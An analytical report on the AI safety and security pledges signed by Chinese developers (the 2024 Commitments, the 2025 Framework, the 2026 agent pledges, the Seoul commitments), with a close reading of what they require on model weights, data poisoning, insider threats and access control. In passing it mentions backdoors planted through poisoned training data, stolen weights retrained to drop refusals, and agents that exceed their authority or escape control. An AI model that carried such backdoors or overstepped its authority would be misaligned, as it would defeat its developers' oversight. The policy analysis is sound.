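# What Chinese AI developers have promised and shown about security and internal access

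## Who signed, and what there is to protect

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), six voluntary promises about how they develop and run AI systems. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose R1 model made it famous outside China a few weeks later. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) issued the text, which covers many of the same topics as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that the British and South Korean governments had announced in Seoul that May. A revised version with a seventh promise followed in July 2025.

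Several of the promises concern security, meaning the protection of models, data and internal systems from people who should not have access to them, possibly including some who work for the company. The questions for each signatory are what it has promised and how much of that outsiders can check.

Outsiders can read a company's pledge and compare it with the law, but it is harder to check what the company does. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field, reviewed the previous year in *AI Safety in China* (2025). The section on companies deals with public pledges and executives' remarks because the companies disclosed so little about their internal safety practices. Company reports describe controls in the company's own words, and nobody outside can see who copied a file or whether a manager had to approve it. Occasionally a security researcher finds a server that a firm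 left open, or a dispute with an employee reaches a court. Failures therefore come to light more often than working controls do, and a firm with no known incident may have good security or may have been lucky.

### What a developer has to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are ordinary files, hundreds of gigabytes for a large model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, outside the developer's control. With further training, they can also remove the refusals that the developer put in. Theft is only partly a concern for Chinese developers, since many of them publish their weights for anyone to download. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, described open-source AI as an area where Chinese products are especially competitive. A thief would want the unreleased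 weights, either of a model still in training or testing or of a version that the company decided to keep to itself.

Training data and code include the text and images a model learned from, the programs that cleaned them, the training software, and notes on failed experiments. Most developers keep much of this secret even when they publish weights. Attackers could steal this material or tamper with it, and someone who can slip material into the training data can change the model's behaviour, which is known as data poisoning. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that drafted the Commitments, discussed the problem in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a research report on AI safety governance published in January 2026. It warned that training can embed false information, private details or a deliberate backdoor in a model, and that engineers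 then struggle to trace the fault to its source. CAICT also noted that companies' older data-security rules often do not cover where training data come from or how staff clean them.

User and business data are the conversations people have with a chatbot, the documents they upload, their account records, and whatever corporate customers connect to the system. The Commitments use the term operational data (业务数据) for much of this. A leak would mostly harm people outside the company, and publishing the model's weights does not reduce that risk.

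All of this is stored on servers, so an intruder who controls the right one may reach the other three kinds of asset. Often no break-in is necessary, because an administrator has left a database or service open to the internet. Such an exposure is a security failure whether or not anyone exploited it. CAICT gave an example involving DeepSeek's models but not the company's own systems. Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own computer, left a network port open by default and asked for no password. Through that port, an attacker could reach a privately run copy of a DeepSeek model, take sensitive material, feed the system false information or knock it offline. The fault lay in Ollama's defaults, and whoever ran the server was responsible for it. Once a model's weights are public, its developer no longer controls much of the security around it.

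An outside attacker has to get past the company's defences, while an insider, who may be an employee, an intern or a contractor, already has a working account. The term "insider threat" covers the harm an insider can do, on purpose or by carelessness. The distinction blurs in practice, because a hacker using a stolen staff password looks like that member of staff to the company's computers.

Companies use a few standard controls against insiders, which also limit what someone can do with a stolen password. Least privilege gives each person and program only the access needed for the task. Access logs record who opened, changed or copied what, so that investigators can reconstruct events. Two-person approval prevents anyone from taking a sensitive step alone, such as exporting model weights. Separation keeps the machines that train models apart from those that serve the public, so that access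 to the chatbot does not give access to the research cluster.

CAICT recommended several such measures in its report. It advised companies to apply least privilege to their cloud operating systems, restrict traffic between network zones and check identities by more than one factor. But this advice is in the chapter on deploying systems. The chapter on developing models covers choosing a model, training data, alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and testing, but not who inside the laboratory may access the weights. The omission is notable because the same think tank wrote the Commitments.

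### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) can mean either "safety" or "security". In English-language AI policy, "safety" usually means that a system does not cause harm, and "security" that nobody can attack, steal or misuse it. Translators have to pick one word or print both, and they don't do this consistently.

Both the 2024 text and its 2025 revision have 人工智能安全承诺 in their Chinese titles, but their English titles differ. The 2024 version became "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments", and the revision became the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), issued by CnAISDA, a network of institutions. The translation of 安全 also varies within that bilingual document. A 安全 team is a "security and safety" team, 安全 applied to data is "security", and a phrase about the 安全 and reliability of models becomes "safety and reliability".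 Most of these choices are sensible in context, but they are the translator's, because the Chinese text does not mark the distinction between safety and security.

Official translations vary too. According to Concordia AI, the English version of a major Communist Party decision of July 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure the "safety" of AI, while translations of some earlier documents had used "security". New America's *Translation* (2019) of an earlier AIIA pledge uses "secure/safe". When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, CAICT reported the change by printing both names in English, presumably because the usual Chinese name would have been the same before and after.

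Because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", it is harder to hold a company to its word. A firm that reports a 安全 team may mean engineers who guard its servers, staff who stop the chatbot from producing banned content, or a group that does both. Content control is a major part of 安全 in China. The AIIA and CAICT launched a joint benchmark in April 2024 that tests content, data security and the ethics of science and technology, and Concordia AI judged that the AIIA's benchmarking dealt mostly with typical content concerns. An English reader who sees "security" may therefore think of protected servers when the company means content filtering, and one who sees "safety" may skip a sentence about encryption. The only way to avoid these mistakes is to check what each sentence requires the company to do.

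### The bodies behind the Commitments

The AIIA dates from 2017, and its members include most of China's large technology firms as well as leading universities. It had already tried self-regulation in May 2019, with a draft "joint pledge". Singer argues that this kind of work tends to come before legislation. He says that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that laid the ground for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If he is right, a voluntary promise made through the alliance may deserve more attention than its legal force would suggest, because it could form the basis of later regulation.

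CAICT comes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the AIIA. The two bodies are hard to tell apart because CAICT serves as the alliance's secretariat and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls the AIIA a part of CAICT. CAICT says it drafted the Commitments and issued them through the alliance. So officials at a ministry's think tank wrote the document and then gathered the signatures, although it reads as a promise by industry.

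The promises carry no penalty, but the ministry's backing gives companies a reason not to ignore them, since the ministry matters to their business. Concordia AI noted that the signatories had no deadline for carrying them out. CAICT has collected disclosures from companies about what they have done, but its report leaves testing those disclosures to future work. CAICT also has ties to some of the companies it would be checking. Its report thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their guidance and support.

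CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, came later. Its founders launched it in February 2025 on the margins of the AI summit in Paris, and they present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not seem set up to test models independently. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT itself. (The Chinese name ends in "network", which is more accurate than "association".) As of October 2025, Elmgren and his co-authors wrote, it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. When CnAISDA issued the 2025 revision, CAICT again led the work. So far, there are no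 grounds to expect CnAISDA to inspect companies' access controls.

### The seventeen signatories

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University has an English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in AGORA, its database of AI laws and policies. The text ends with the signatories' registered names, which are not always the names the public knows.

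| Familiar name | Known for | Signing entity in the English text |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | online retail, cloud services, Qwen models | Alibaba (China) |
| Baidu | search engine, Ernie models | Beijing Baidu Network Technology |
| ByteDance | Douyin and TikTok | Beijing Volcano Engine Technology |
| Megvii | face recognition | Beijing Megvii Technology |
| 01.AI | language-model start-up | Beijing Zero One Everything Technology |
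| DeepSeek | open-weight language models | Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research |
| Zhipu AI | GLM language models | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology |
| 4Paradigm | AI software for businesses | Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology |
| Huawei | telecoms equipment, chips | Huawei Technologies |
| iFlytek | speech recognition | iFlytek |
| Ant Group | the payment service Alipay | Ant Technology Group |
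| 360 | antivirus software | 360 Security Technology |
| SenseTime | computer vision | Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology |
| MiniMax | language-model start-up | Shanghai Xiyu Technology |
| Tencent | the messaging service WeChat | Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems |
| China Telecom | state-owned telecoms operator | China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology |
| China Mobile | state-owned telecoms operator | China Mobile Communications Group |

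DeepSeek, the best-known signatory, appears in that English text as "DeepQuest", a fair literal translation of its Chinese name, 深度求索. ByteDance and MiniMax do not appear under their usual names either. Singer and Concordia AI both count DeepSeek among the seventeen, and Concordia AI also lists MiniMax, so neither company's participation is in doubt.

The registered name also matters because it may limit whom the promise covers. ByteDance signed through Volcano Engine, its cloud-services business. China Telecom used a subsidiary that specialises in AI, while China Mobile signed as the parent group. DeepSeek has its headquarters in Hangzhou, but the entity on the list is a Beijing company. Signing through an operating company is ordinary practice, and the officials who collected the signatures no doubt think of ByteDance as having signed. But if a researcher employed by another ByteDance company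 misused a training cluster, Volcano Engine's promise, read strictly, may not cover that person. CAICT has described a related problem inside large firms. One business department is usually responsible for AI safety, but the systems also involve the IT, research and legal departments, and CAICT observed that a small unit has trouble getting a large group to act.

The exact day of signing is uncertain. AGORA gives 1 December 2024 as the date of both proposal and enactment, but that was a Sunday, and the date looks like a placeholder from compilers who knew only the month. CAICT gives only "December 2024", and Singer, writing on 28 January 2025, said "last month". The month is enough to place the signing before DeepSeek's database exposure of January 2025.

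Some prominent developers, including Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest, are missing from the first list of signatories, from December 2024. Moonshot is the most conspicuous absence because by January 2025 it had released a reasoning model that Singer ranked alongside DeepSeek's as a competitor to OpenAI's o1. Lack of interest in AI safety does not explain these absences very well. The chief executives of all three start-ups spoke about it at a Beijing conference in June 2024, as did the chief executive of Zhipu, another language-model start-up, which was among the first to sign. Baichuan's compared advanced AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to wipe out humanity, and Moonshot's raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own. CAICT counted 22 signatories in its January 2026 report but did not name the five newcomers, so companies missing from the first list may have signed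 since.

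## The December 2024 commitments and their 2025 revision

Three of the six commitments concern who can access a signatory's models, data and systems. Commitment I covers who is responsible for 安全 inside the company and what the company does when it publishes a model, Commitment III covers data, and Commitment IV covers infrastructure. In the other three, companies promise to test models before release, tell the public about a model's limits and risks, and do research.

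CAICT published the revised version, the 2025 Framework, in Chinese and English side by side. Its English wording of Commitments I, III and IV nearly matches the China AI Industry Alliance's 2024 English text, so the Chinese is a fair guide to both. The Chinese also clarifies a few points that are unclear in the translation.

### Commitment III: data

Commitment III protects training data and operational data differently. For training data, signatories promise to adopt protection policies, back them with technical measures, and "detect and promptly address data poisoning incidents". The promise about poisoning is not limited to outside attackers, so it also covers employees who plant false examples. A company would break this promise if it had no way to detect poisoned data, or if it detected some and did nothing.

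It is less clear whether the Commitments cover theft of training data. If someone copied the data and left the originals intact, the company could argue that it had kept its word, because the passage names only poisoning as a specific harm and its stated aim is accurate, reliable data. In the heading, companies do promise 安全 for training data, which ought to include confidentiality. In a report on AI risk governance from the same month, CAICT went further and advised companies to build a secure training environment to prevent unauthorized access to the data. The Commitments do not include that advice.

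The commitments use stronger wording for operational data. Signatories promise 加密存储与访问控制, "encrypted storage and access control", so that only authorised people can reach business secrets, users' private information and the knowledge bases that users upload. A knowledge base is a collection of documents that a customer gives an AI service for the model to consult, such as a law firm's contracts. A product that kept this promise would work roughly like the question-answering system CAICT later described, which stores users' material under fine-grained permissions and answers each user only from what that user may see.

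The protection applies against anyone without authorisation (授权), including staff. An employee who read strangers' conversations out of curiosity would put the company in breach. But the signatories did not specify who gives the authorisation. A user may assume it means their own consent, while a company may take it to mean a manager's approval or a software setting. Read literally, the promise would allow a company to give all its engineers standing permission to read every chat. The principle of least privilege would rule that out, but the Commitments do not include it.

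The Chinese text is also slightly narrower than the English. It refers to encryption in storage, where the English has only "encrypt", so the promise may not cover data moving between machines. It also bars the model from "illegally output[ting]" (非法输出) the protected material, where the English has "unauthorized outputs". If a chatbot revealed one customer's price list to another, the output would be unauthorised, but whether it was illegal would depend on the contract and the law.

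Signatories promise here to ensure (确保) a result, so a single leak of user data breaches the commitment even if the company had good procedures. DeepSeek's exposed database of January 2025 is the obvious example.

### Commitment IV: infrastructure

In Commitment IV, companies promise to monitor and protect "the software and hardware used in AI system deployments" and to run regular penetration tests, in which staff or hired specialists attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. They also promise an incident-response plan with emergency procedures, a clear assignment of responsibility (责任分配) and improvements after an incident.

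This protects the servers, networks and programs that run a model during deployment. The likely adversary is an outside attacker, though a tester can also play the part of a dishonest employee.

The companies promise to have certain capabilities and procedures but do not guarantee that these will work, so a successful break-in would not in itself break the commitments. A company would break them if it ran no tests, had no response plan, or suffered the same failure twice because nobody had fixed the cause. An outsider could hardly establish any of this. After a leak, for instance, a company could produce a response plan, and outsiders would not know whether it had existed before the leak.

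The signatories also promise to "identify and report security vulnerabilities", without saying to whom. This most naturally means that testers report to the company's own managers. Commitment IV contains no promise to tell users, the regulator or the public about an incident. In Commitment V, on transparency, companies promise to disclose their governance measures and their models' risks, but not leaks. A signatory could therefore handle a serious break-in privately and still keep to the Commitments.

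In its December 2024 report, CAICT was more concrete about infrastructure than the Commitments, which use only the general words "monitoring and protecting". It recommended monitoring how people use computing resources, to catch anyone who monopolizes or abuses them, and authenticating machines with hardware fingerprints and cryptographic checks. Monitoring use would help against a dishonest insider.

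### Commitment I: a responsible person and open releases

In Commitment I, the least technical of the three, each company promises to designate someone responsible for 安全 (安全负责人) and to have a specialist team that assesses risks. It also promises to set "risk baselines" that fit its actual needs and to manage risk throughout development and deployment.

Having a responsible person matters for security because otherwise no department is in charge of access decisions. But the company does not have to publish the person's name, and the text does not specify how senior they must be or whether they can overrule a product team. Because 安全 means both "safety" and "security", the job could go to someone who works on content filtering and has never dealt with server permissions. A company with nobody in the role would clearly have broken the commitment, but it is hard to see what else would count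 as a breach.

For open releases, signatories promise 相应的安全措施, which the English version translates as "appropriate" measures, though "corresponding" would be as good a translation. Each company decides what the measures should correspond to, perhaps the model's abilities or the risk baseline it has set for itself. The danger comes from people who download the model and misuse it, so the time to act is before or at release. A company that published a capable model without testing it would have trouble claiming that it had taken any measures, but one that ran a few tests and added a usage policy could call that appropriate, and nothing in the text would prove it wrong. The signatories also did not promise to withhold a model that turned out to be dangerous.

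### Are model weights a "business secret"?

The Chinese word for weights, 权重, does not appear in the 2025 Framework, and neither version mentions weights in English. The closest term is 商业秘密, translated as "business secrets", which is also the ordinary Chinese term for trade secrets. Unreleased model weights are among the best examples of an AI company's trade secrets, so whether the signatories promised to protect them depends on how one reads the sentence about operational data in Commitment III.

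The best evidence that Commitment III could cover model weights comes from its drafters. In a report published in December 2024, the same month it issued the Commitments, CAICT warned that attackers could steal, copy or alter a model's core structure and weight parameters. It listed the leak of 商业秘密, the term used in Commitment III, as one of the consequences. Commitment III also doesn't specify whose secrets it protects, so they could include the company's own. Weights could reasonably be called operational data too, since they sit on production machines alongside customers' data when a model is serving customers.

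The grammar, however, supports a narrower reading. Companies promise to encrypt 业务数据, the data from their business operations, and business secrets are mentioned only as something this encryption will protect. The sentence therefore does not cover a secret stored elsewhere, such as a half-trained model on a research cluster. The heading of Commitment III refers to training data and operational data, and model weights are neither in the usual sense of those terms.

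The way CAICT sorts risks makes the generous reading even harder to support. Its December 2024 report divides AI's technical side into data, algorithms and models, software, and infrastructure. It puts theft of weights under models, along with the advice to encrypt a model's "core parameters and weights" against reverse engineering and theft. Its advice on data covers lawful sources, anonymisation and poisoning. If CAICT sorted the Commitments in the same way, a promise about weights would belong in Commitment II, which covers models, but there the companies promise only tests. The drafters plainly knew how to call for encrypting weights, because they did so in the report that same month.

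The sentence ends with companies promising that AI models will not illegally output the protected material, which also suggests that the commitment does not cover model weights. A chatbot may well repeat a customer's contract to the wrong person, but it does not output its own weights. (A rival can train an imitation on a chatbot's answers, but this copies the model's behaviour, not its weights.) The drafters seem to have had in mind information that passes through a model, mostly users' information.

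The promise probably does apply to one kind of weights, those of a model trained on a client's confidential files. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so someone who steals such a model may be able to extract some of the files. Protecting the client's secrets therefore requires protecting the weights. But this reasoning would not extend to the general model on which the custom versions are built, which is usually the more valuable target.

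On balance, the narrow reading is more convincing. A signatory that lost its unreleased weights could point to the text and say that it had not broken Commitment III. The drafters may have had an innocent reason to leave out a clause on guarding weights. Many signatories publish their weights, and others, such as the telecoms operators and Megvii, are not known mainly for large language models, so the clause may have seemed irrelevant to much of the list. But the drafters almost certainly knew of the idea, because the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which CAICT discussed in its report, include a pledge on insider threats.

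### Does "deployment" include training?

Commitment IV might close part of this gap, since protecting weights requires protecting the machines that store them. But its promise to monitor and protect covers deployment (部署), while companies build and store new models on training clusters, which are large groups of linked computers.

Elsewhere the drafters distinguished development from deployment. Commitment I refers to risk management throughout 开发部署, "development and deployment", so they named both stages when they meant both. CAICT's December 2024 report gives one set of advice for development, training and testing and another for deployment and use, and its January 2026 report keeps this division. In CAICT's vocabulary, then, a training cluster is not part of deployment.

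The wider reading has some support. Commitment IV is headed "Enhance infrastructure security", and a training cluster is infrastructure. Only the promise to monitor and protect contains the word "deployment". The penetration tests look for hidden dangers in "the environment" (环境), and the response plan is for infrastructure incidents in general, so both could be read as covering the whole company. CAICT also knew that training systems were at risk, since the December 2024 report warned of backdoor attacks on the computing power, networks, software and hardware closely tied to training.

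CAICT has not always kept to its own division, either. The deployment chapter of its January 2026 report gives the signatory iFlytek as an example of good practice. The company had audited the code of its model-training platform, along with its public interfaces and web administration pages, and had tried to break into them. Including a training platform here is weak evidence that the boundary is looser than the chapter headings suggest. The example comes under code security, and whoever placed it there was probably thinking about code, not about the meaning of 部署 in a pledge from a year earlier.

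A company that wanted to honour the spirit of Commitment IV would include its training clusters, and the wording on tests and the response plan gives it good reason to. The duty to monitor and protect, however, is more naturally read as covering only systems in service. Commitment I also applies to training, because it covers risk management throughout the life cycle. But under Commitment I a company promises only to have processes for identifying and handling risks, and it chooses which risks to look for.

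### Employees, logs and second approvals

Neither version mentions employees, contractors, access logs or approval by a second person. A six-paragraph pledge for seventeen very different companies can't be expected to include that much detail. A promise to control access also implies some rules about staff, since a company has to decide which of its people get access, and a properly set up system will keep logs. For operational data, the signatories have in effect promised to guard against insiders, though neither version uses the term.

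That argument does not extend beyond operational data. Suppose an engineer with a legitimate account on a training cluster copies the weights of an unreleased model to a private drive and takes them to a competitor. Commitment III probably does not apply because the weights are not operational data, and Commitment IV's duty to monitor systems probably does not apply because the model is not in service. The company has a responsible person and a risk process, so it has kept Commitment I. It could meet the literal terms of every commitment without logging the copying or requiring a colleague to approve it.

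CAICT's fuller advice would not have helped much here. In December 2024 CAICT recommended rules for personnel (人员管理制度) that set out the duties of the people who design, develop and test AI systems, so that they recognise and reduce the product's risks. The report does not mention that these employees might themselves be a risk. It also advises companies to assess their outside suppliers of software, hardware and data and to agree with them on each side's responsibilities, which would catch some problems with contractors. The Commitments also leave out suppliers.

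### What changed in July 2025

According to CAICT, the 2025 Framework builds on the 2024 text and adds material on international cooperation and on preventing risks from frontier AI (the most advanced systems). A comparison of the two English versions confirms this.

| Promise | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Organisation | Responsible person, specialist team, risk baselines, "appropriate" measures for open releases | Same content; "security and safety" in several places that had "safety" |
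| II. Testing | Expert attacks on models before release or update | Same, with the grammar corrected |
| III. Data | Measures against poisoning; encryption and access control for operational data | Same; the "user-uploaded database" is now a "knowledge base" |
| IV. Infrastructure | Monitoring, penetration tests, incident response | Same; testers simulate "risk scenarios" where they had simulated "risks" |
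| V. Transparency | Disclosure of governance measures, limits and risks | Word for word the same |
| VI. Research | Study of bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Study and prevention of misuse in high-risk settings |
| VII. Cooperation | None | International dialogue, public education, skills training |

The small differences in Commitments I, III and IV look like translation choices. "Knowledge base" is the more accurate English for 知识库. The added "security" in Commitment I probably does not extend the promise about safe open releases to cover security as well. The Chinese has only 安全, which can mean either safety or security, and CAICT did not mention any change to that promise when it presented the Framework.

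In July 2025 the drafters left the passages on data and infrastructure unchanged, half a year after researchers had found DeepSeek's open database. They evidently saw no need to add a line about exposed servers or a duty to report incidents.

The change to Commitment VI matters more. In 2024, companies promised to examine agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and AI-driven robots for bias and uncontrollable elements. The 2025 version replaces those examples with misuse (滥用), and companies now promise to assess its risk and guard against it in high-risk settings. This gives some indirect support to protecting weights, because a thief could use an unreleased model for whatever the developer meant to prevent. The drafters did not draw this connection, and a company that publishes its weights faces the same problem without any theft.

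Commitment VII is about taking part in global discussions, sharing risk management experience, and teaching the public about AI. It does not concern access, except that a company could choose to share what it has learned about security.

### What holds the signatories to the text

The preamble describes the promises as industry self-regulation (产业自律). The signatories adopt them as a code of conduct and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" (社会各界监督, "supervision by all parts of society"). The text provides no penalty, auditor, complaints procedure or way to expel a company that breaks its promises.

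Self-regulation was a deliberate choice. In December 2024 CAICT argued that lawmaking is slow and tends to lag behind technology, while an industry's own standards and tools can respond sooner and work alongside government regulation. That makes sense when the technology changes every few months. But companies have encrypted databases and restricted staff accounts for decades, so speed is not much of a reason to leave these protections to voluntary promises.

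Public oversight works best when the public can see whether a company has kept its promise. Anyone can check whether a signatory has published a description of its model's risks, as Commitment V requires. But the public can't see how a company handles access to operational data until something fails. Company disclosures help a little, and CAICT counted 18 companies that had made them by July 2025. The testing still to come could use sandboxes (closed test environments) or third parties, partly to verify those disclosures.

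It is unclear whom the 2025 Framework binds. The members of CnAISDA, mostly research institutions, launched it. CAICT said that it would work with "signatory companies" (签署企业) to carry it out but published no list of them with the text. The disclosures companies made that July followed the six headings of the 2024 commitments. It is safest to assume that the seventeen companies have signed only the 2024 commitments and that the Framework states what CAICT would now like them to do.

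The preamble also differs slightly between the two languages. In Chinese, such commitments are key to winning 社会信任, the trust of society. The 2025 English version has "the trust of the international community" instead, and the 2024 English version is similar. Whoever translated it seems to have had foreign readers in mind, and reassuring them does not require the detail an engineer would need to act on the promises.

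### Pledges about AI agents

The 2025 revision removed agents from Commitment VI, but two pledges specifically about agents followed in 2026. In July the China Internet Association, an industry body, released a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) listed Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's Volcano Engine among the 31 first signatories. All four had also signed the 2024 Commitments. Sina's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) reported that the companies would set up risk controls at each step, from collecting the data to storing and processing it. Officials from the industry ministry and the market regulator attended the launch, where CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained the pact's contents.

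The July pact partly overlaps with the promise on user privacy in Commitment III, but it responds to the wider access that agents may need. A chatbot receives what a user types into it, while an agent that books travel or answers email may need the user's accounts, contacts and payment details. "Authorisation" therefore has to cover permission for the agent to act as well as permission for the company to hold the data.

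Twenty organisations issued the second pledge, a self-discipline pledge on the development of agents (智能体发展自律公约), at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, on 4 November 2026. IT Home, in *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*, named nine of them: CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Xiaomi, Volcano Engine and Douyin. DeepSeek was not among those nine, but the article left the other eleven unnamed. CAICT presented the pledge as a way of carrying out guidelines on agents that three government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China and the industry ministry, had issued in May. Global Times, in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, reported that the guidelines' basic principles include safety and controllability.

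The November pledge has eight measures, several of which promote the industry, for example by helping different companies' agents work together. The security measure is more specific than anything in the 2024 Commitments. *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026) reports that developers promise to assess risks, monitor agents while they run, control their behaviour, and include a circuit-breaker for abnormal behaviour (异常熔断). These steps are meant to stop defects or outside attacks from making an agent exceed its authority (越权操作), leak private information or get out of control. Users are to keep the final say over important matters.

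An agent that exceeds its authority resembles an insider threat, since it already has legitimate access. Runtime monitoring and a circuit-breaker are sensible controls for such an agent, and would be just as sensible for people. But neither Lianhe Zaobao nor IT Home reported any measure aimed at staff, and nothing in the reported measures would stop an engineer who had the same permissions as an agent and used them in the same way.

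Developers also use agents internally to write code and run experiments, and such an agent may be able to read unreleased weights. If the pledge applied to these agents, it would add some control over internal access that the 2024 Commitments lack. The reported measures mostly concern users' rights and dealings between different companies' agents, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of products. As with the earlier promises, there is no reported penalty for breaking the pledge. IT Home wrote that the organisations behind it would take the lead in carrying it out and accept supervision by industry bodies and the public.

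## The Seoul pledge on insider threats signed by three Chinese firms

Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, three of the seventeen companies that signed the 2024 Commitments, also signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (the Seoul Commitments). Signatories promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The 2024 Commitments, which are domestic, contain no similar promise.

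### What the Seoul signatories promised

The Seoul Commitments open with eight best practices that signatories promise to implement, followed by eight numbered paragraphs. Both parts include a promise about model weights, but the two promises work differently.

The promise to invest in safeguards is in the Seoul text's opening list and applies to every frontier model, however dangerous the company thinks it is. But a company promises only to invest, so a theft would not in itself break the promise, and almost any spending on security would count towards keeping it. The text doesn't define "insider threat safeguards". Security staff would normally take the term to include access logs, least privilege and a second person's approval for sensitive steps, but a signatory could choose other measures. The promise doesn't cover weights that a company has already published.

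In paragraph II, companies promise to set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that they would consider intolerable without adequate countermeasures. Paragraph III commits them to explaining how they will keep risks within those thresholds, for example through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". In the extreme, under paragraph IV, they promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risk below the thresholds. Weight security matters here because a thief who copies a model can train away its refusals of dangerous requests.

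Paragraph III on its own only requires companies to describe what they will do. The duty to act comes from Paragraph VI, where companies promise to follow the earlier paragraphs and to assign people and resources to the work.

The pledge applies to "frontier" AI, which the Seoul text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company some months behind the leaders could claim that its models fall outside this definition, although that would be awkward for a firm that signed a frontier pledge.

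Signatories also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out a company's risk thresholds, how it will test for them and what it will do when a model reaches one. Paragraph VII lets companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, so they aren't expected to publish a list of employees who can open the weights. They should still share more with trusted outsiders, such as their home government.

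Companies can say a good deal about weight security without helping a thief. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found measures on weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, uses security levels devised by RAND, an American think tank, and recommends higher levels for more dangerous abilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It recommends level 2 or above for a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. Publishing these levels doesn't reveal the specific protections, but it lets readers ask later whether the company met them.

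### How the three came to sign

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories in May 2024. The UK government emphasized in its press release that companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. According to Singer, the people behind the pledge had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he cautioned that those that didn't sign were not necessarily uninterested.

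China's government did not sign the Seoul Declaration, which governments issued at the same summit, though it had signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and would sign the one in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). This matters a little for Zhipu's pledge, because companies that signed are supposed to take input on thresholds from their home governments as appropriate, and to share with those governments what they can't publish.

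MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). All four promised to publish a framework that was due three days later, when the Paris summit began. Singer had written ten days earlier that more Chinese signatures in Paris would revive voluntary commitments. The other fourteen signatories of the 2024 Commitments, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not join.

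### The two texts side by side

| Subject | Seoul Commitments (May 2024) | 2024 Commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Investment in safeguards for unreleased weights; security controls as part of risk mitigation | No mention; at most an indirect reading of "business secrets" |
| Insiders | "Insider threat safeguards" | No mention; access control on operational data also applies to staff |
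| User data | No mention | Encrypted storage and access control |
| Infrastructure | "Cybersecurity", in order to protect weights | Monitoring and protection of deployed systems; regular penetration tests |
| Incident response | Steps for a model that reaches a risk threshold; incentives for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Response plan for infrastructure incidents, with assigned responsibility |
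| Open release | No separate promise; the rule against deploying a model above the threshold applies | "Appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases |
| Thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk; no development or deployment if the company can't stay below them | "Risk baselines" that the company sets for itself, with no stated consequence |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025, then public reporting on how the company carries it out | Disclosure of governance measures and of models' limits and risks |

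Singer argued in January 2025 that Chinese and Western companies were converging. Both groups had promised to attack their own models in search of severe threats, to be open about what those models can and cannot do, and to set up the internal organisation to do so. Some of the wording was identical, and he thought there was good reason to believe the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. He also saw a pattern of China launching a domestic project shortly before joining an international one. In 2023, for instance, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration.

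He also said the Chinese text was more comprehensive on the security of data and critical infrastructure and had a specific line on open-source releases, while the Seoul text was mainly about red lines, his term for the thresholds.

The signatories of the Seoul pledge did not mention users' conversations, uploaded documents or data poisoning. A company could give all its customers' files to outsiders without breaking the pledge, as long as doing so made no frontier model more dangerous.

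He is also mostly right about infrastructure, because penetration tests and a response plan are more concrete than "cybersecurity". However, the Chinese promise to monitor and protect covers systems in deployment, while the Seoul promise covers unreleased weights wherever the company stores them, including on a training cluster that holds its most valuable model.

The Chinese text is fuller on security overall, but it is weaker than the Seoul pledge on model weights and insider threats, a difference Singer did not list. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek had promised nothing specific about protecting its models from theft.

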